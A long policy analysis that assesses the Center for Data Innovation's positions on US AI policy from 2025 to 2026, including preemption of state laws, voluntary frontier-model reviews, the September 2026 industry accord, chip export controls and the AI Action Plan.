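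These are good reasons to doubt that a kill switch would be enough, but most supporters can argue for one without claiming that it would be. A fire extinguisher is useful even though someone must find the fire and repair the damage. Kertai's security objection is stronger, because a badly protected switch could cause an outage that no AI system would have caused by itself.

### Preemption before a national standard

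In March 2025, Omaar hoped that better federal standards would reduce the demand for state AI laws. By December, when Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge those laws, Castro wanted federal law to displace them. He wrote in *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message* that "federal preemption is essential". He argued that a general-purpose technology depends on a national market, and that conflicting state rules would fragment that market and weaken the United States against its competitors.

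His support had conditions. He approved of the order's exceptions for child safety and for the states' own purchases of AI, which he said left states free to set policies that affect only their own operations or residents. He also liked the plan to evaluate state laws on their merits, because some might offer useful ideas. Above all, he said that an executive order could not resolve the issue and that Congress had to act, though the order would put pressure on it by raising "the cost of federal inaction".

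The exception for procurement fits Castro's principle well, since a state that buys software is a customer like any other. The exception for child safety is harder to reconcile with it, because a company that offers the same chatbot in every state may redesign it for the whole country to satisfy one state's child-safety law. Castro evidently thought some disruption of the national market was acceptable when the aim was important enough, but supporters of other state laws can make the same argument.

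The main objection to Omaar's position is that it would remove state protections before Congress has replaced them. If the lawsuits succeed and Congress still does nothing, companies will be free of the state rules and the public will lose the protections they provided. Omaar's own reasoning supports this objection, because if states legislate for lack of federal standards, the remedy is to supply those standards first.

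Castro could reply that the order also required the White House to draft a national law, and that the White House published recommendations for Congress in March 2026. In *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy*, Castro (2026) praised them for addressing "legitimate public concerns without smothering innovation". Whittaker (2026), speaking for the center-left think tank Third Way, disagreed in *Statement on the White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. She said the framework was "heavy on rhetoric but light on real solutions" and lacked the detail needed to protect children or keep energy costs down. Her criticism matters to Castro's case because a national framework can replace state laws only if its rules serve the same purposes.

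### A voluntary review with secret benchmarks

CDI's next spokesperson on an executive order was Maldonado, who had recently left a state legislature. In *New Executive Order Takes Constructive Approach to AI Cybersecurity Risks*, her statement on Trump's cybersecurity order of June 2, 2026, she welcomed a step toward "more unified, national AI infrastructure" but did not mention the dispute with the states. She praised the administration for working with frontier developers and for "explicitly rejecting mandatory licensing requirements". She advised officials to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and to give trusted allies access to the new tools.

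Critics objected to the order for opposite reasons. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought Trump had created the basis for workable regulation but should have made it mandatory. A developer that expects bad results can stay out of a voluntary scheme. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, agreed with Maldonado about licensing but warned that officials would gain influence by choosing "trusted partners" and coordinating the release of models. Voluntary cooperation could then become "an unofficial system of AI governance".

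CEI's warning gained some support within two weeks of the order, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had declined to license models but could still take them off the market. CDI responded on August 3 by asking Congress to define the government's shutdown authority in law, with clear standards and proportionate safeguards, according to ITIF's *Data Innovation*. This was a better response than simply welcoming the absence of licensing, because companies cannot plan around a power that has no written limits.

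Maldonado also did not discuss the order's shift toward pre-deployment evaluation. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment, although the Action Plan had already called for the institute to evaluate them for national security risks. Omaar had wanted open-source tools and public standards to inform state lawmakers and companies, which the June order's classified benchmarks cannot do.

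Even the rules for taking part in the voluntary framework were hard to find. Agencies had until August 1 to design it, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, a group of advocates was still asking Trump to publish it. Secrecy makes sense for a test that attackers could exploit, but less sense for the procedure for submitting a model.

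### The accord of September 29

On September 29, 2026, the day Trump told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", six companies signed an accord with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They promised stronger internal controls and independent audits, but the accord has no legal force. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented it as evidence that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

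CDI does not appear to have responded formally to either the order or the accord. It published a post about Democrats and data centers on the day of the announcement and one about open-source AI in Europe the next day. ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation Blog* lists no post on the order or the accord through December 2, and ITIF's *News Room* lists no press release on either through mid-November. CDI's analysts may have commented elsewhere.

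CDI's silence is surprising because it had welcomed similar voluntary commitments in 2023. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, reacted much as one might have expected CDI to. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* called the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, though one that left questions open. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies could still decide how much oversight they would face.

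The audits will test that objection. The companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). If each company writes the standard it is audited against, a clean report will be little help in comparing its safety with a competitor's.

The AI Safety Institute, since renamed twice and now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could supply a common standard. In CDI's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, published in November, Castro asked Congress to support the institute and spend more on AI safety research.

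## Adoption, data and exports: the response to the AI Action Plan

### Adoption before discovery

In the March 2025 submission, Omaar put AI adoption ahead of the AI Safety Institute and wanted the White House to make adoption across the whole economy the "cornerstone" of its plan. She took Britain as a model because its officials look for promising uses of AI, test them in public services and expand the ones that work.

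Omaar wanted federal agencies to work with industry on an adoption strategy for each sector, remove unnecessary rules and set "grand challenges". One would promote AI-powered robots, which she thought were underused in American factories because they were expensive and hard to integrate. The National AI Initiative Office, which dates from Trump's first term, would lead the effort. Omaar saw no need for a new institution but said the office needed a full staff, enough money and a clear mandate.

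To show what was at stake, Omaar cited China's "lights-out" factories, which run around the clock without human workers, as "concrete proof" of what proactive policy can achieve. Her one example, a Xiaomi smartphone plant, shows that a company can automate that kind of production, but she did not show that government policy was the reason or that the same investment would pay off in other industries.

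Omaar's second recommendation was to use AI for "structural transformation", which she distinguished from scientific discovery. A new drug is a discovery, while a better way to allocate scarce hospital beds improves the system that delivers drugs to patients. She argued that companies will invest in discoveries they can sell but have less reason to repair the systems around them, so the government should fund research on those systems.

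She illustrated this with UnitedHealthcare's alleged use of AI to cut off nursing care too soon. Omaar favored fixing such models, since nearly a third of American health spending goes to administration and abandoning AI would preserve that waste. She recommended research like INVASE, a Cambridge technique that uses two neural networks to explain another model's decisions. One network picks out the patient details that probably influenced a decision, such as age or injury severity. The other checks how well those details account for the model's output.

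The example supports only part of Omaar's argument. UnitedHealthcare adopted AI without federal encouragement, so a lack of adoption was not the problem. INVASE might reveal that a model had ignored a patient's broken leg, but it could not make the insurer pay. Getting an insurer to pay when it saves money by ending care early also takes a rule or the threat of a lawsuit, and she proposed neither in this part of the submission.

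### A foundation for data

Omaar also wanted a National Data Foundation, which would do for data what the National Science Foundation (NSF) does for research. She contrasted it with Britain's proposed National Data Library, which would organize and catalog data that public bodies already hold. She thought that in many important fields the data did not exist or was too poor for AI, so her foundation would fund new datasets, including in the private sector. It would also support techniques for sharing sensitive data without exposing it.

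Omaar returned to the subject on May 29, 2025, in comments on the government's next AI research plan. She cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developers could use up the supply of high-quality public web text between 2026 and 2032 (Omaar, 2025). One substitute is synthetic data, which AI models generate. Omaar wrote that it tends to omit rare cases, that it can contain false information that later models learn, and that a model's performance collapses if synthetic data entirely replaces real data in training. She wanted federal research on how to mix synthetic and real data safely.

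Omaar also asked for research linking a system's design to the results its users want. The Veterans Health Administration, for example, was testing an AI tool that gives diabetic patients health information. Engineers know many ways to make such a tool more reliable, but she said there was little research on which ones matter most. This request was more practical than her first recommendation, which was to make "unlocking" AI the guiding goal of federal research.

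Omaar's diagnosis of the data problem was sound, but she did not estimate what a data foundation would cost or explain why NSF could not do the same work. NSF has since taken on some of that work, awarding $83 million to expand the data infrastructure that researchers use alongside computing and AI, and starting another program to make existing research datasets usable by AI. Both efforts deal mainly with data that scientists already have, so they are closer to the British library than to Omaar's plan to create missing data.

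### Partners in Africa

The submission's last recommendation was that the United States compete with China for African partners. Omaar wrote that China had signed an AI cooperation agreement with the African Union in April 2024 and promised investment in research, training and infrastructure, while the United States had offered "vague commitments". She proposed economic partnerships like the US technology initiative with India, which removes regulatory hurdles and encourages companies to work together.

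Open-source models would support these partnerships. Many African developers already preferred models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Omaar argued that free American models would build lasting commercial ties. This is plausible where developers learn one company's tools and later buy its services. But a free model creates only a weak tie, because users can run it on Chinese hardware and replace it when a better one appears. The promised Chinese investment in training and infrastructure would be harder to match with free models.

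### Two claims about export controls

Omaar's advice on export controls was mixed. She first argued that the "whack-a-mole" controls on AI chips did little to slow China and damaged American companies. The controls targeted the chips used to train models, she wrote, but progress increasingly depended on inference, or running a trained model, which relies more on memory and efficient software. China had stockpiled older chips that were still good for inference and could still buy NVIDIA's H20, which beat the more powerful H100 at some inference tasks. Meanwhile, American chipmakers were losing a huge market.

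Omaar also asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to tighten export controls. Chinese chipmakers were still getting high-bandwidth memory from South Korea and manufacturing tools from the Netherlands and Japan, and some companies were obtaining restricted equipment through intermediaries in countries like Malaysia. She wanted controls on components and packaging materials, stricter enforcement, and American jurisdiction over any technology that used American intellectual property, wherever it was made.

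She described the restrictions she wanted to keep as "targeted". Her two claims could be consistent if she meant selling China finished chips while withholding what it needs to make its own, so that Chinese companies remain dependent on American suppliers. This might work because, according to the Action Plan's text in AGORA, the United States and its allies have near-monopolies on many chipmaking components and processes, which makes substitutes hard to find.

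Omaar did not draw that distinction, however, and she gave two reasons why controls were failing. Closing loopholes makes sense if China is getting around the controls, but better enforcement will achieve little if they target the wrong kind of chip. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, starts from the same shift toward inference but treats it as a reason for concern about H20 sales. Inference chips now help developers generate training data and carry out reinforcement learning, so large deliveries would help Chinese companies build frontier models as well as run them.

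Her complaint that controls drive customers away from American technology also applies to her own proposal. A Dutch or Korean supplier that wanted to keep selling to China would have a reason to design its products without American intellectual property.

CDI's later statements on chips did not settle what "targeted" meant. When the administration let NVIDIA resume H20 sales in July 2025, *Allowing Nvidia's H20 Sales to China Strengthens U.S. AI Leadership* (Castro, 2025) called the decision "a welcome course correction". Castro's *Letting US Companies Sell Second-Tier Chips to China Is the Right Move* reassured critics that selling the H20 was safe because it was far weaker than NVIDIA's best chips and "even the older H200", which remained restricted. Omaar had earlier stressed the H20's strengths to argue that controls were failing.

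Five months later, Trump decided to allow H200 sales too. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) defended the decision, arguing that NVIDIA now had better chips. By that reasoning, almost any chip becomes safe to export once its successor is on sale. Castro had said that controls should stay where they "clearly advance national security", but neither he nor ITIF specified how powerful a chip must be for controls to do that.

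Exporting more chips while tightening controls on Chinese chipmaking would also benefit NVIDIA, a listed ITIF donor, by giving it more customers and weaker competitors in China. The argument may still be right, but NVIDIA's interest is a good reason to ask for a clear limit.

### Chip rules and the model gap

Since the submission, the US government has loosened some chip rules and tightened others. According to Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*, the Commerce Department withdrew Biden's AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, which would have restricted chip exports to many countries. The H20 decision followed in July. But in September, according to ITIF, China banned its companies from buying NVIDIA products. ITIF took the ban as evidence that American restrictions had helped China promote its own chipmakers. The ban also shows that lifting American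 controls may not win back the Chinese market, since the Chinese government can close it too.

The H200 became eligible for export in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would consider applications case by case, subject to security requirements. Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of covered advanced chips intended for customers outside the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). ITIF had supported the sales but opposed a 25 percent fee because it would leave chipmakers less money for research.

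The H200's importance is disputed. ITIF argued that China already had spare computing capacity and did not need the chip to compete. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations media briefing said that the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that China had no plans to match it for two years. If the speaker is right, ITIF's claim that restrictions speed up Chinese chipmaking is a weaker argument for allowing exports, because exports would supply chips that Chinese companies could not soon make themselves.

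In November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to tighten controls instead. A new rule aims to stop companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes from using restricted chips through data centers elsewhere. It also requires licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Omaar had named Malaysia as a loophole 20 months earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had already criticized "mixed signals" in February, when the government was reopening chip sales to China and Congress was considering limits on remote access.

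The controls' effect on the gap between American and Chinese models is harder to establish. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the gap was closing quickly and cited DeepSeek's rise, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. That fits Omaar's claim that controls had not slowed China much, but China might have caught up faster without them. The quality of a country's best model also does not show how many copies of it the country has enough chips to run.

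### Two statements in July 2025

In her first statement on the Action Plan, Omaar praised its support for infrastructure, deregulation and exports. She also welcomed its regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out AI under a regulator's supervision, and its projects for particular industries.

She warned that public support would depend on visible gains. This is a useful test because people can judge whether they have gained without knowing anything about AI. But energy bills, one of her examples, are an awkward choice because the plan calls for "vastly greater energy generation" to supply AI, and customers could end up paying for new power plants and lines before AI saves them anything.

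The second statement, *President Trump's AI Executive Orders Will Advance US Goals of Global AI Dominance*, covered the three executive orders that Trump signed with the plan. Omaar expected faster data center construction to lower costs for American companies and the export program to open new markets. Cameron Kerry, who contributed to Brookings' review of the plan, was less sure about exports. The export order promotes complete packages of hardware, data systems, models and applications, and Kerry thought such an "all-or-nothing sales pitch" would put off countries that want to control part of their own AI.

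Omaar also praised the order on ideological bias, saying it would encourage models that "foster accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". Her wording closely follows the first of the order's two principles, on truthfulness. She did not mention the second, which requires models to be neutral and not to favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

Critics object that this second principle imposes the government's own idea of neutrality, since the order names only one side's beliefs as dogma. Sorelle Friedler wrote in the Brookings review that decisions about what an AI system may generate "are not for the government to make". Her colleague Nicol Turner Lee added that "objective truth" means different things to different communities, and that models inevitably reflect their data and developers.

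The usual reply is that the order governs only what the government buys. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Zvi Mowshowitz shared some of the critics' worries but found the order reassuring on this point. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. It also lets suppliers comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing any ideological judgments, for example by publishing the instructions they give a model.

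This reply answers the charge of direct censorship, but CDI's own statements weaken it. In March, Omaar called the government a "market shaper" whose purchases influence what companies build, and in July she praised the order for using "the power of the purse" in this way. A company that sells one model to everyone may well change it for all its customers to keep federal contracts. The disclosure option reduces that pressure if officials accept disclosure as enough.

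### What the plan adopted

| What Omaar recommended | What the Action Plan contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption strategies for each sector | Efforts in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture to set standards and measure productivity; regulatory sandboxes | Partly adopted |
| A fully staffed National AI Initiative Office | No mention; a council of agencies' chief AI officers coordinates adoption within government | Absent |
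| Research on AI for structural transformation | Testbeds in areas such as healthcare delivery, and pilots in public services; most research proposals concern science and AI itself | Partly adopted |
| A National Data Foundation | No new institution; data quality standards and secure access to federal data | Absent |
| Standard contract terms | A procurement toolbox to make buying AI more uniform, but no standard terms | Partly adopted |
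| A larger global market share for American AI | A program to promote full packages of American AI abroad | Adopted |
| Wider and stricter controls on chipmaking | New controls on manufacturing subsystems and more monitoring of diverted chips; no specific controls on memory or packaging materials | Partly adopted |
| Partnerships with African countries | No mention of Africa | Absent |
| Support for open-source models | A "supportive environment" for open models, with the choice left to developers | Adopted |

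These matches are weak evidence that CDI influenced the plan, because *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, from NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments, contains 10,068 responses. Just Security compared about a dozen of them and found that most respondents wanted a stronger Bureau of Industry and Security, most complained of slow AI adoption in government, and several supported open models. Among them, only CDI proposed a National Data Foundation or emphasized partnerships with Africa, and the plan included neither.

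The White House listed Omaar's statement of support alongside those of Amazon, Meta and the Oil and Gas Workers Association. This shows that officials found her praise useful after they finished the plan, but not that they used her advice while writing it.

### EPIC's objections and the science budget

EPIC saw the plan as a gift to large technology companies. Its *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) objected to two deregulatory measures. One tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when allocating federal money, and to limit funding if those rules might make it less effective. The other tells the Federal Trade Commission to review its Biden-era investigations and orders for any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Omaar had praised the removal of "regulatory frictions" without saying which ones she meant. EPIC's objection matters for her own test of public support, because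 faster public services are unlikely to win over people who believe that AI has cheated them.

Raj Korpan, another contributor to the Brookings review, argued that the administration was undermining its own plan by "gutting" the National Science Foundation (NSF). The plan relies on the NSF for testbeds, research computing and work on making AI more reliable. Yet the administration had canceled more than 1,600 of the agency's grants, by Korpan's count, and wanted to cut its 2026 budget by more than half. Mowshowitz, who liked the plan, also asked how its research goals fitted with such large cuts to academic science.

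When the White House proposed the cuts in May 2025, it said that its budget "maintains funding" for research on AI and quantum computing at key agencies, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). Even if the budget did so, AI research also depends on students, laboratories and mathematics that other grants pay for. Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts. It reduced funding for non-defense research by about 5 percent overall, instead of the 21 percent that the administration had requested, according to the Stimson Center's *Reverse Sputnik*. Korpan's warning about the budget mostly did not come true that year, but the canceled grants had already disrupted research.

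Omaar submitted CDI's comments on the research plan in May 2025, less than four weeks after the White House proposed the cuts. She asked for several new kinds of federal research but did not mention the budget, nor did she mention it in either of her July statements. Yet in 2023 she had told the Biden administration that it needed to keep funding research if it wanted better AI standards.

The Center's parent organization, ITIF, was much more outspoken. Its *Twenty Percent Cut to Federal R&D Would Cost the US Economy* (2025) estimated that a 20 percent cut in federal research spending would save $620 billion over ten years but shrink the economy by nearly $1 trillion. In April 2026, ITIF (2026) warned that broad cuts to NSF would weaken the country's ability to compete with China. That July, ITIF's *Comments to OMB Regarding Its Proposed Rule to Revise the Guidance* (2026) criticized a proposal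 to cut NSF's budget by 54 percent in 2027, though ITIF's own dollar figures, from $7.2 billion to $3.9 billion, imply a cut of about 46 percent.

CDI may have left the science budget to ITIF's other analysts, and its silence does not mean it approved of the cuts. But the budget affected whether agencies could carry out the Action Plan, and Omaar had raised the same question about Biden's order. Officials who read only CDI's comments on AI research would not have learned that ITIF thought cuts to federal research would do serious economic damage.
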